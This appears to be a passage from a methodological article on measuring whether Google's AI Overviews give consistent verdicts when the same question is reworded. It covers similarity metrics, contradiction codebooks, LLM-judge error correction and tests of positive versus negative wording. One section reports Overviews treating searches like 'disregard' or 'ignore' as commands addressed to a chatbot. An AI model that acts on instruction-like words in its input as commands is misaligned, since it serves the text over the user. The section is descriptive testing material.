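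Some embedding models can partly distinguish reversals from paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the best two models scored a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But word overlap varies in real answers, and no single cut-off worked well across different amounts of it. The test sets had only ten sentence pairs of each kind and came from one project, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The same basic problem appears in Cao's much larger collection.

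Cosine similarity is probably worse at detecting disagreement between longer answers. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a pair of long sentences about grant funding that differ by two words and have a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the cosine to 0.98. An Overview is longer still, and its verdict may be one sentence in ten.

### Ahrefs' claim that Overviews never change their mind

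The best-known figure for the stability of Overviews is an average cosine of 0.95. It comes from an analysis by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-tracking tools, which Linehan reported in *AI Overviews Change Every 2 Days (But Never Change Their Mind)*. The analysis covered more than 43,000 search terms, each with at least 16 recorded Overviews over a month. The text changed 70% of the time from one record to the next, and on average only 54.5% of the cited pages overlapped. Linehan concluded that Overviews keep rephrasing a stable consensus and do not change their "opinion" from day to day.

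A cosine of 0.95 can't support that conclusion, because it lies in the middle of the range Cao found for sentences and their negations. Linehan doesn't name the embedding model, and the scale varies a lot between models. One family of models Cao tested gave at least 0.6 even to pairs of sentences that people had rated as having almost nothing in common. The average may also include the 30% of cases where the text didn't change. If it does, and those cases scored 1, the changed Overviews averaged about 0.93.

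Many of the search terms may not have produced a verdict that could change. Linehan's examples are "renters insurance" and "best protein powder", and an Overview can't contradict itself about renters insurance the way it can about a dose. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches and found that Overviews do sometimes change their verdicts on yes-or-no questions.

The Ahrefs result shows that repeated Overviews stay on the same subject. It doesn't show the effect of rewording, because Ahrefs repeated each search unchanged. To check whether cosine similarity can measure agreement between verdicts, a researcher can reverse the verdicts in 50 saved Overviews by hand and score the edited copies against the originals. If the copies score about as high as ordinary repeats, the measure can't detect reversals. Even the best automated measure in *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) had a rank correlation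 of 0.80 with people's judgements of how consistent a model's responses were. That may be good enough for ranking a large set of questions, but not for deciding whether two particular answers conflict.

### Labelling the verdict

Labelling each answer yes, no or mixed records its verdict directly. The easiest way to assign the label is from the opening words. But Grossman and colleagues found that only 33.4% of Overviews on debate questions, such as whether the military should use robots, opened with an affirmative or negative response, so this method would leave the other two thirds unlabelled. It would also mislabel an answer like the one about Vasquez Rocks, which opened with a no but contradicted itself further down.

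The label should record what the answer says about a fixed statement, such as "150 mg a day is safe". A "yes" to "Is 150 mg a day unsafe?" then counts as denying the statement, so a tester can compare it with answers to "Is 150 mg a day safe?"

Mixed answers need their own rule. A plain yes and "usually, but ask your midwife" get different labels, although both could be true. Conversely, two answers can both say yes to 150 mg while one gives a limit of 200 mg and the other 300 mg. They get the same label, but a woman who has 250 mg a day would draw opposite conclusions from them. Finding such conflicts requires comparing the full answers.

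### A codebook for contradictions

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* has the most detailed published scheme for Overviews. It counts two answers as consistent unless one contains clear evidence against the other, so extra detail alone does not make them inconsistent. It sorts inconsistent pairs into three types, which the following examples from its data illustrate.

| Type | Question | AI Overview | Featured snippet |
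|---|---|---|---|
| Direct opposites | Is it unsafe to eat feta when pregnant? | Yes, it can be unsafe | Lists feta among the safe dairy foods |
| Numerical mismatch | How long does baby acne last? | A few weeks or months | A few days to a couple of weeks |
| Other mismatch | Can pregnant women eat ice cream? | Yes, if it is pasteurised and has no raw egg | Enjoy it like other sugary treats |

Three people applied the scheme to 100 samples and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so the coders disagreed about a quarter as often as they would have by chance. They discussed their disagreements before labelling the rest. Two coders reached 0.98 when they judged whether an answer was relevant, so contradiction is evidently harder to judge, even for people with written definitions.

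An Overview and a featured snippet appeared together on 322 results pages. The coders compared the full answers and, separately, the parts Google highlighted, since some readers look only at those.

| Result | Full answers | Highlighted parts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct opposites | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Numerical mismatch | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other mismatch | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| All inconsistent pairs | 32.3% | 40.7% |

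These figures compare two boxes' answers to the same question. They don't show which box was right or how often an Overview contradicts itself when someone rewords the question. The same study's experiment with "safe" and "unsafe" wordings scored the tone of the answers rather than whether they agreed. Some of the conflict between the two boxes reflects disagreement between the websites they drew on.

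The total of 32% also includes pairs of answers that could both be true. In one numerical mismatch, the Overview said babies can start eating cereal at around six months, and the snippet said that by seven or eight months a child can eat various foods, including infant cereal. Another pair counted as inconsistent because the snippet explained how to pick up a newborn when the question was how to bring one up. Only about six of the 322 pages had directly opposite answers, so the rate of strict contradiction, where both answers can't be true, must lie somewhere between about 2% and 32%.

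The total also depends heavily on the mix of questions. Numerical mismatches affected 57% of full answers to "when" questions. Direct opposites occurred only with yes-or-no questions, where they made up 11%, though that figure must be based on a handful of pages. A tester who uses this codebook should therefore report each type of disagreement separately for each kind of question.

Scorers have to decide whether to compare full answers or only the highlighted text. In reply to a question about brie, one highlight named the soft cheeses but left out the words telling pregnant women to avoid them. Scoring only the highlight would miss the warning, but a score based on the full answer wouldn't reflect what a hurried reader took from it. Counting hidden Overviews would have lowered the overall consistency rate, since 31% of them were consistent with the snippet, compared with 67% of visible ones.

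### When a model can replace human judges

Reading pairs takes time, and a test with 100 questions, two wordings and three runs of each produces 900 comparisons between wordings. A language model can label them in minutes. The codebook study did not use one, partly because earlier research in a similar search setting had found a correlation of only 0.62 between a model's ratings and people's.

Whether a model is a good enough judge depends on the task, so the tester has to check it on the task at hand. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. It leaves out each person in turn and compares how well the model and that person agree with the others. The model passes if it does at least as well as half of the people, after an allowance for its lower cost.

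*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every example. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much the agreement changes. It repeats this many times on random samples of the items. By default, the model passes if there is good evidence that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. With human agreement of 0.74, as in the codebook study, disagreement is 0.26 and would have to stay below 0.286, which means agreement above 0.714.

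Omar and colleagues ran this test with 18 models and 20 datasets, and found that about 100 items were often enough. The models passed in 35.3% of combinations, or 47.3% when each model used the instructions that suited it best, so it is worth trying several sets of instructions. However, a tester can't assume that a strong model will pass.

A model that passes can still give a badly wrong contradiction rate. Suppose it catches 90% of real contradictions (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of consistent pairs (its specificity). If 5% of pairs really contradict each other, the model will flag 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%. About two thirds of those flags are false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old correction from medical screening:

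true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8, or 5%. However, the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from pairs that people have labelled, and those estimates have errors of their own. Write t for the corrected rate, f for the flagged rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. If the model judges n pairs and people label m₁ contradictory and m₀ consistent ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

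[f(1 − f)/n + t²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)²c(1 − c)/m₀] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

If the model judges 1,000 unrelated pairs and people label 100 of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points, so an estimate of 5% would be compatible with no contradictions at all. If people labelled 200 random pairs without the model, the margin would be about 3 points. Lee and colleagues show more generally that a model judge improves on human labels only for some combinations of accuracy and true rate. This judge makes the estimate worse when contradictions are rare.

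The same model would still be useful for finding contradictions. It would flag about 140 of 1,000 pairs, and people could read those and confirm about 45 of the 50 real contradictions. They could then read a random sample of the unflagged pairs to estimate how many the model had missed.

The model may also judge answers to one wording less accurately than answers to the other. For instance, it might misread "no" as a warning when the question asked whether something was unsafe. This would create a difference between wordings that exists only in the scoring. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one set of human labels can correct the scores of several systems, since even a small remaining bias can reverse the result when two systems are nearly tied. The same caution applies to wordings, so people should label some answers to each wording.

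Smaller models trained to detect contradictions can also be unreliable. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, one that Frias tried scored 0.83 on the first set of sentences but only 0.53 on a set written separately.

### Subtracting disagreement due to chance

Even with perfect scoring, some answers will contradict each other, as they do when the identical question is repeated. Let p and q be the probabilities that two wordings get a "yes", with every other answer a "no". Answers to the two different wordings disagree with probability p + q − 2pq. Two answers to the same wording disagree with an average probability of p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this average from the first probability gives (p − q)², or 0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09 in the earlier example of 90% and 60%. The square root, 0.3, is the difference in how often the two wordings get a yes, and most readers will find it easier to understand.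 For a reversed question, p and q must both refer to the same statement, such as "150 mg is safe".

In practice, p and q are unknown, and squaring the observed difference overstates the effect on average, because random error also pushes the two shares apart. Counting pairs avoids this bias. Suppose the first wording gets 9 yeses in 10 runs and the second gets 6. Squaring the difference gives 0.09, or 9 percentage points. Of the 100 pairs that combine the two wordings, 42 disagree. Within the first wording, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, and within the second, 24 of 45 do, for an average of 36.7%. The excess is 42% minus 36.7%, or 5.3 percentage points.

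This estimate is sometimes negative. A tester should keep the negative values when averaging over questions, since replacing them with zero would produce an apparent effect even if wording made no difference.

Mixed answers change the calculation slightly. If any difference in label counts as disagreement, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences between the two wordings' shares of yes, no and mixed. If only yes against no counts, the result can mislead. For example, one wording might get 50% yes, 10% no and 40% mixed, while another gets 70% yes and 30% no. Yes-no conflicts then occur in 22% of pairs between the wordings and in an average of 26% of pairs within them, so the excess is minus 4 points, even though the second wording has clearly made the answers more definite. Reporting the three shares for each wording would show this change.

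Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use the same comparison for any measure of similarity. They collect several answers to each version of a prompt, then compare how similar the answers are between versions with how similar they are within the original version. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the difference each time. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the original one, with a small adjustment. They shuffle the answers instead of the similarity scores because scores that share an answer are related.

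They point out that the test detects only differences that appear in the chosen score. Their own examples use the cosine of embeddings, which could miss a reversed verdict, and using verdict labels instead fixes this. With only three runs of each of two wordings, there are 20 ways to divide the six answers, so the smallest possible p-value for one question is 0.05.

### Keeping the versions of a question together

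The analysis should keep all versions of a question together as a matched group. Suppose rewording lowers the share of yes answers from 90% to 60% for one question and raises it from 60% to 90% for another. Pooling the two questions gives 75% for both wordings, which hides the effect. Calculated separately, the excess disagreement is 9 percentage points for each question. Matching also keeps a wording from looking less reliable only because the tester tried it on harder questions.

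Pairs from the same group are not independent evidence. Five wordings of one question make ten pairs, and if one wording gets a different verdict from the rest, four of those pairs contain conflicting verdicts. Counting these as four separate findings would make the result look far more certain than it is. The tester should calculate one figure per question and average those figures. The tester can then estimate a margin of error by drawing random samples of whole questions, keeping every version and repeat of each.

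Some studies report the share of questions for which any two answers disagree. This share rises with the number of answers compared, even when wording has no effect. If every wording gets a yes 95% of the time, running two wordings once each will produce a contradiction for 9.5% of questions, and running five once each will do so for 23%. Such figures are comparable only between studies that used the same number of wordings and runs.

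A tester who adjusts a model judge's instructions on one set of answers and checks the judge on another should also keep the answers to all versions of a question in the same set. Otherwise, the judge may do well on the check because the instructions suit those particular questions, and then do worse on new ones.

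## Testing the effect of rewording a question

To test rewording, a tester writes several versions of a question that all have the same correct answer and asks each version several times. If the answers differ more between versions than between repeats of one version, the wording affects the answer. It is hard to write versions that mean the same thing and to find out why the answers differ when they do.

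### Writing a graded set

Grading the versions by how much of the question they change helps to explain their effects, though it doesn't predict how large each effect will be. Cosmetic edits, such as dropping a question mark or writing out an abbreviation, leave nearly every word in place. A keyword version removes the question's grammar. Synonyms replace some of the words, and lay phrasing rewords the whole question the way someone might ask a friend. If only the synonyms change the verdict, the system may be failing to match two expressions for the same thing.

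| Grade | Version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Is 150 mg of caffeine a day safe during pregnancy? | Nothing |
| Cosmetic | Is 150 mg of caffeine a day safe during pregnancy | No question mark |
| Cosmetic | Is 150 milligrams of caffeine a day safe during pregnancy? | Abbreviation written out |
| Word order | During pregnancy, is 150 mg of caffeine a day safe? | Same words, new order |
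| Keywords | 150 mg caffeine a day safe during pregnancy | No question form |
| Synonyms | Is it OK to consume 150 mg of caffeine daily while pregnant? | "OK", "daily", "while pregnant" |
| Lay phrasing | I'm expecting a baby. Can I have 150 mg of caffeine a day? | First person, everyday words |

Every version keeps the amount, the time period and the pregnancy. The shorter search "caffeine pregnancy 150 mg" would not count as a rewording, because it leaves out "a day" and "safe". Replacing "safe" with "harmful" would reverse the polarity, which needs a separate test. A tester can check the effect of a contraction by running the last version again with "I am" in place of "I'm", since the original has nothing to contract.

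The first-person version reflects how some people search. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, said in a June 2026 interview that people increasingly write longer questions that include the word "I" and describe their situation, according to PPC Land's *Liz Reid says paywalls kill traffic and AI Mode favors niche publishers*.

A tester is unlikely to guess how other people would phrase a request. In a study by the audience-research company SparkToro, covered by Search Engine Journal, 142 people each wrote their own request for advice on headphones for a travelling relative. Almost no two requests looked alike, and their average score for similarity of meaning was only 0.081. A good way to get lay phrasings is to describe a situation to several people and ask what they would type. Some will add details or leave out the dose, so the tester still has to check that each version keeps the original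 meaning.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends three to five paraphrases for each need. The table has six, which raises the risk of a false alarm. If each comparison with the original has a 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists, six independent comparisons have a 26% chance of showing at least one. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008, for each comparison keeps the overall risk below 5%. Since every comparison uses the original, it also makes sense to ask the original more often than each rewording. If the total number of searches is fixed and the variances are similar, the best ratio is the square root of the number of rewordings, which here is about 2.4 to 1.

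The base questions should include some on obscure subjects. Goyal and colleagues warn that an audit limited to popular Reddit communities could overstate how stable the whole system is. A tester who asked only about caffeine could make the same mistake, since many pages give the official limit.

### Checking that the meaning is unchanged

People who didn't write the versions should check them before anyone has seen the answers, because the writer already knows what each version was supposed to mean. Three people are enough for most sets, and at least one should know the subject. Each person compares a version with the original and tries to describe a case where the two would have different correct answers. If anyone finds a plausible one, the tester drops or repairs the version.

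Planting a few faulty versions helps identify checkers who are reading too quickly, such as anyone who approves both of the following questions. "Is 150 mg of caffeine safe during pregnancy?" could refer to a single dose. "Is 150 mg of caffeine a day good for you during pregnancy?" asks about a benefit, so "no" would be a reasonable answer even though the amount is within the limit.

Keyword versions need a slightly different check because they don't state a question. Checkers who haven't seen the original question can write down what they think the person wants to know. If one reads "150 mg caffeine a day safe during pregnancy" as a request for a list of suitable drinks, the version is ambiguous. People do search this way, so the tester may want to keep it, but should report its results separately.

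### Whether a box appears

Rewording a question can change whether an AI answer appears at all. The most direct evidence comes from Grossman and colleagues, who found in December 2025 that the share of their 1,000 questions that got an AI answer fell from 86.2% to 76.5% after Gemini had reduced the questions to keywords. A gap of 9.7 percentage points is far too large to be chance in a sample of this size. Random variation in whether a box appears wouldn't explain it either, since that would affect both versions about equally.

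However, some of the keyword versions were less specific than the original questions. In the researchers' example, "when was the first cell phone call made" became "first cell phone call", which someone might just as well type to find out who made the call. Two of the researchers read 50 of the searches Gemini wrote, but they checked only that each one kept the original topic. The 9.7 points therefore combine the effect of dropping the question form with the effect of no longer specifying what the person wants to know.

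The second effect can be very large. Grossman and colleagues found Overviews for 17.4% of product searches such as "star lamp projector galaxy". Gemini then wrote questions based on such searches, including "What is the best star lamp projector for a small room?", and 92% of these returned an Overview. But this is not a rewording, because the question asks for a recommendation, while many people who type the product's name want to buy one.

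Length may also explain some of the sevenfold gap that Xu and colleagues found between questions and other searches, because questions tend to be longer. The researchers published rates by length for all searches and for those not phrased as questions, so readers can work out the rates for questions by subtraction.

| Words in the search | Questions | Other searches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.3% | 12.6% |
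| 4 | 57.6% | 17.0% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 18.5% |
| 6 or more | 66.9% | 38.7% |

Among searches of three to five words, questions were about 3.5 times as likely as other searches to return an Overview. Among the longest searches, they were 1.7 times as likely, so much of the sevenfold gap probably comes from length, or from what people look up in long searches. A keyword version should therefore be about as long as the original question. The one in the caffeine set has eight words, and the question has ten.

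The first word of a question may also affect whether an Overview appears. In the same data, Overviews appeared for 34 of the 35 searches that began with "can", but for only 55.5% of the 533 that began with "is". These searches were about different things, so the figures don't show that changing "Is it safe to have" to "Can I have" makes one more likely. A test should still include this rewording because it is so common.

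Phrasing a search as a question may now have less effect on whether Google shows an Overview. In the seven countries that already had Overviews in 2024, Aral and colleagues found that the share of questions with an Overview rose by half in a year, to 74%, while the share for statements nearly tripled, to 45%. Those increases imply that questions were about three times as likely as statements to get an Overview in 2024 and 1.6 times as likely in 2025. The searches were the same in both years, so the change came from Google.

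To measure the effect, a tester can count the questions for which only one version returned a box. Suppose the tester searches 100 questions, each once as a full question and once as keywords. The box appears only for the full question in 14 cases and only for the keywords in 4. If the form made no difference, each of these 18 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. This method misses an effect that adds boxes for some questions and removes them for as many others. Only repeated searches of each version can reveal such an effect. Testers of health questions should also allow for the fact that Google has removed answers for some wordings and not others.

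### How small edits affect the sources and the text

The best evidence on how rewording affects an Overview's contents comes from an experiment by Grossman and colleagues, who edited 200 searches. They made or undid a contraction in 100 searches (such as "what's" for "what is"), made or undid an abbreviation in 50 (such as "U.S." for "United States"), and added or removed a question mark in the other 50. They compared the sources for the original and edited versions using rank-biased overlap, a measure on which two identical lists score 1.

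| Product | Identical repeat | After a small edit | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 | 29% |
| Ordinary results | 0.86 | 0.74 | 14% |
| Gemini, developer interface | 0.52 | 0.50 | 4% |

The two columns of scores come from different searches. The repeats used a sample of 100 searches chosen to represent all the categories in the collection, while the edits used 200 searches that had something to contract, abbreviate or punctuate. If the sources for those 200 searches were already less stable, the edits would explain only part of the decline. For example, if identical repeats of the 200 searches had scored 0.60 for Overviews, the edits would account for a drop of 0.11 instead of 0.20.

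Gemini's score hardly moved, which is some reassurance, because a generally unstable set of searches should have lowered it as well. But the only way to be sure is to repeat the same 200 searches unchanged. The two searches in each repeat ran at the same time, so anyone doing this should run the original and edited versions at the same time too.

Gemini's score declined only slightly after an edit because its sources already varied so much between identical searches. Its score after the edit was almost the same as that of AI Overviews, so the sources it gave were no more consistent. A percentage decline on its own would make Gemini look like the better product, so a tester should always report the two scores it was calculated from.

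The researchers reported one average for all three kinds of edit. Separate scores would be useful, because an abbreviation can change which pages the search matches, while a question mark adds hardly any information to a search that is obviously a question.

The text changed more when the sources changed more, with a correlation of 0.62 for Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini. We would expect this if different pages led to different answers, although some questions may produce less stable sources and text for other reasons.

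Grossman and colleagues measured sources and words, not contradictions, so these scores don't show how often a small edit reversed the verdict.

Ordinary results are now harder to use as a comparison because Google sometimes gives automated trackers faulty pages, a problem that didn't affect the 2025 data. Nozzle found that these pages had usually lost one word of the search, and that on about half of them most results matched only a single word. If one version of the caffeine question were reduced to "pregnancy" and another to "expecting", ordinary search would look extremely sensitive to wording. AI Overviews would look stable by comparison, because those in Nozzle's examples still answered the full search.

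### Larger changes of wording

In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded that AI search engines are less sensitive to paraphrasing than Google's ordinary results, which seems to contradict the evidence above. They used seven templates to reword each of 100 requests for product rankings, in ten categories such as laptops and electric cars. They sent all the versions to ordinary Google search and to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity with web access, through developer interfaces. They didn't test AI Overviews.

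Five of the seven templates added a request for a short justification of each item, the sources consulted, direct quotations, a confidence score, or an explicit order from best to worst. The other two changed only the question's form, by turning it into an instruction to list products or by reducing it to keywords.

For most templates, the websites Google returned had a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.1 with those for the original request. The similarity was often between 0.5 and 0.7 for the two templates that changed only the form of the request, so Google's low scores come mainly from templates that added a further request. The AI products often scored between 0.3 and 0.7 across the templates. A search engine that receives "include direct quotes" may look for pages about quotes, while a chatbot can treat the same words as an instruction about how to write its answer.

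For real rewordings, ordinary Google search was about as stable as the AI products or more so, which agrees with the results for small edits. The figures from the two studies aren't comparable because Chen and colleagues compared websites and ignored their order, while Grossman and colleagues compared individual pages and gave more weight to the top of the list. Chen and colleagues also didn't report how much the results varied when the same question was repeated, so we don't know how much of the difference between two wordings was chance.

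SparkToro's headphone study varied the wording most, and its results look more stable. Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 responses to requests that the 142 people had written. Search Engine Journal described this as a relatively consistent set of brands. That fairly describes the responses as a whole, but it is less reassuring for a single reader. If a brand appears in 77% of responses, there is a 35% chance that only one of two randomly chosen responses includes it. At 55%, the chance is almost half. The different wordings may have caused only part of this variation, because the chatbots in the study also gave varying lists in response to identical prompts.

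### Finding out why the answer changed

Rewording a question could change the answer in two main ways. The system may find different pages, or the model may process the same pages differently. Grossman and colleagues suggest a version of the second for Overviews, in which a lightweight model with limited reasoning may rely more on the keywords in a search than on what the person means.

The researchers' own comparison gives this idea little support. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash partly because Overviews use a similar lightweight model, and they switched off its extended reasoning to match. Its sources were only slightly less similar after an edit than after an identical repeat. Adding a question mark or undoing a contraction also doesn't change the keywords. The decline of 0.12 for ordinary results is more informative because those results don't need a language model to write them, so at least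 some of the sensitivity probably comes from the search for pages.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports laboratory tests of systems that retrieve documents from a fixed collection before answering. Paraphrases of a question often retrieved entirely different documents. The researchers then gave the model the same documents for every paraphrase to isolate its part in the inconsistency. They attribute the changes in the answers to both the retrieval of documents and the model's writing of the answer.

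A full version of this test pairs each wording with each set of pages. Suppose two wordings of the caffeine question produced the following shares of "yes" answers.

| | Pages found with the first wording | Pages found with the second wording |
|---|---|---|
| First wording | 90% | 65% |
| Second wording | 85% | 60% |

The live product would show only the 90% and the 60%. The other two figures show that changing the pages lowers the share by 25 points, whichever wording the model is given, while changing the wording lowers it by only 5. In this invented case, better retrieval, rather than a better writing model, would remove most of the problem.

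Nobody outside Google can choose which pages a live AI Overview uses. A tester can run the experiment on a Gemini model through the developer interface, but the result would apply to that model and not necessarily to the search product. For the live product, the best substitute is to collect many answers to each wording and compare pairs of answers that cite the same pages. If pairs with different wordings disagree more often than pairs with the same wording, the model is probably responding to the wording itself. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the model may have used pages it didn't cite.

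A tester can check whether a system puts keywords ahead of meaning by changing one and keeping the other. "Trains from London to Paris" and "trains from Paris to London" contain the same words but need different answers. "Is it OK to consume 150 mg of caffeine daily while pregnant?" and "I'm expecting a baby. Can I have 150 mg of caffeine a day?" share few important words but need the same answer. A system that relies too much on keywords should give similar answers to the first kind of pair and different answers to the second. A system that finds the wrong synonyms should fail mainly on the second kind.

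### When a search reads like a command

In May 2026, Google answered searches for the single word "disregard" with an AI Overview that treated the word as an instruction to a chatbot instead of defining it. According to MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026), "ignore", "stop" and "remember" had the same effect. Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* added "dismiss". Google told MacRumors that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that it was working on a fix.

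Reid later explained in more detail that Google had been extending its dictionary definitions to many more words and languages, and that the AI system treated some of the new words as instructions. "The system thought it was a command instead of a definition," Reid said, as PPC Land reported. Google had fixed the fault by the time of the interview in late June.

Similar misreadings occurred with whole phrases. In mid-June, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) described a Reddit user who had searched for "you mean a lot to me" and received a reply that seemed flirtatious. The model had apparently responded to the phrase as a message addressed to it.

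These cases show that an AI Overview can fail because of how the model interprets a search, even when suitable pages, such as dictionary entries for "ignore", are easy to find. But they are weak evidence that the model would misread a complete question about caffeine, because a single word gives it little context and a full question is much harder to mistake for a command. Reid also said that Google checks medical and financial searches more thoroughly before it launches a change.

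It does suggest two useful additions to a test. A tester could include versions that begin with an instruction, such as "Tell me whether 150 mg of caffeine a day is safe during pregnancy", to see whether the form of a command still matters in a longer search. They could also compare "Is it safe to ignore a mild nosebleed?" with "Is it safe to leave a mild nosebleed alone?", since only the first contains one of the words that caused the fault.

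## Testing positive against negative wording

People often search for only one side of a question. In the first of 21 experiments described in The Psychologist, Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky asked participants to choose search terms on six topics. According to Scientific American, between 9% and 34% of the terms were narrow, depending on the topic. To learn about caffeine and health, one participant used "caffeine negative effects", while others used "benefits of caffeine". If an answer box favours the side suggested by the search wording, people with opposite expectations will each think they were right.

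The obvious test is to replace "safe" with "unsafe" in a question and see whether the search box still gives the same fact. Studies of negative wording have also added "not", used questions that assume something is harmful, or changed the emotional tone. These changes affect the correct answer differently, so a test that mixes them can't show why an answer was wrong.

### Four changes and their correct answers

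The original question is "Is 150 mg of caffeine a day safe during pregnancy?", and the correct answer is yes, because the common official limit is 200 mg.

| Change | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite adjective | Is 150 mg of caffeine a day unsafe during pregnancy? | No, it is below the limit |
| "Not" | Is 150 mg of caffeine a day not safe during pregnancy? | It is safe, because it is below the limit (a bare yes or no is unclear) |
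| Assumed conclusion | Why is 150 mg of caffeine a day harmful during pregnancy? | The assumption is wrong, because the amount is below the limit |
| Emotional tone | I'm really worried. Is 150 mg of caffeine a day safe during pregnancy? | Yes, it is below the limit, perhaps with some reassurance |

"Unsafe" works well as the opposite of "safe" because it means little more than "not safe". "Dangerous" is stronger, and someone could fairly describe a food with a small risk as neither safe nor dangerous. Answering "no" to both "Is it safe?" and "Is it dangerous?" would therefore not be a contradiction.

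A question that assumes a conclusion doesn't ask for a yes or no, so the tester records whether the answer corrects the assumption, ignores it or accepts it. It helps to ask the same question about 400 mg, where the assumption agrees with official advice. If the box explains the harm in both cases, it is probably accepting whatever the question assumes.

Emotional tone should not affect the verdict, though it may reasonably affect how the answer begins. The sentence added to convey emotion must not contain medical information. For example, "I'm worried because I have high blood pressure" could change the correct advice as well as the tone.

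### Why "Is it not safe?" is ambiguous

"Is it not safe?" can mean "Is it unsafe?" It can also mean "Surely it's safe?", when the speaker expects agreement. For 150 mg of caffeine, the correct reply is "no" on the first reading and "yes" on the second. The replies are ambiguous too, because "no" could mean "no, it isn't safe" or "no, you're wrong, it is safe".

In a July 2026 laboratory study, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom showed how much positive or negative wording matters for language models. Probability operators are words such as "probably" and "must". A typical test item states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is correct that Savir is probably there. The researchers wrote the negative version of some questions in two ways, "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?", and counted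 the same answer as right for both.

Across 29 models, accuracy fell from 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" to 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". It fell much more for some of the strongest models.

| Model | Accuracy, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy, "not correct" or "not valid" | Share of "yes", "incorrect" or "invalid" | Share of "yes", "not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
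| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.5% on these yes-or-no questions, far worse than guessing, which suggests that it was answering a different question. If we read "Is it not correct…?" as "Surely it's correct?", about 82% of its answers are right. The model may have handled the logic correctly but treated the question as a request for agreement, as many people would.

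Accuracy on questions containing "not" varied with the phrasing. It was 56.5% for "Is it not probable that…?", similar to the results for "Is it false that…?" and "Is it incorrect that…?", but only 29.2% for "Does it not follow that…?" The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could and recorded only the first word of each answer. An AI Overview usually contains a full sentence, which is easier to interpret. A tester should still use "unsafe" for the main comparison, test "not" separately, and score the answer's full statement about the dose instead of its first word.

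### Early reports from live search

Some of the best-known examples come from featured snippets, which contain no AI-written answer. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Snippets Show Contradictory Information, Study Finds* reported on an investigation by Sarah Presch, a director at the search-marketing company Dragon Metrics. When Presch searched Google for "link between coffee and hypertension", she got a Mayo Clinic snippet about caffeine causing spikes in blood pressure. When she searched for "no link between coffee and hypertension", she got a passage from the same article saying that caffeine has no long-term effect.

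Both passages can be true, since a short rise in blood pressure doesn't necessarily have lasting effects. But two people who each read only one of the snippets would get opposite impressions of the same article. Google replied that people can find other viewpoints by scrolling down. Presch found similar conflicts on political and news topics, but we can't estimate how often they happen from a collection of striking examples.

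Two studies from 2024 reported that AI search products also favoured the side implied by the question. For *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people about answers from Perplexity, You.com and Bing Copilot. Nineteen mentioned a lack of balance in answers to opinionated or charged questions. One said an answer seemed to conform to the question even though its cited sources discussed "all the negatives and positives". If so, the system had found balanced pages but the model had used only one side of them. However, these are users' impressions, and the study was not designed to measure the effect by asking each question in opposite forms.

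For *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge* (2024), Li and Sinnamon sent 48 popular searches to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity every day for a week in June 2023. Software scored the tone of each search and each of the 1,008 responses from −1 to +1. Li and Sinnamon reported that the tone of the responses depended partly on the search.

However, their positive and negative searches asked about different things. "Climate change benefit" scored 0.76 and "will climate change kill us" scored −0.57, but even a perfectly accurate system would answer these two in different tones, as with Google's iguana questions. To find out whether wording biases an answer, a tester has to ask about the same fact in both positive and negative terms.

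### Safe and unsafe questions in AI Overviews

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* compared positive and negative wording in live Overviews. The researchers took 157 yes-or-no questions, 134 about pregnancy and 23 about baby care, and wrote a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each. For example, they searched for "Can infants have juice?" and also asked whether juice was "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. They ran all 471 searches from New York on 8 and 9 April 2025 without signing in.

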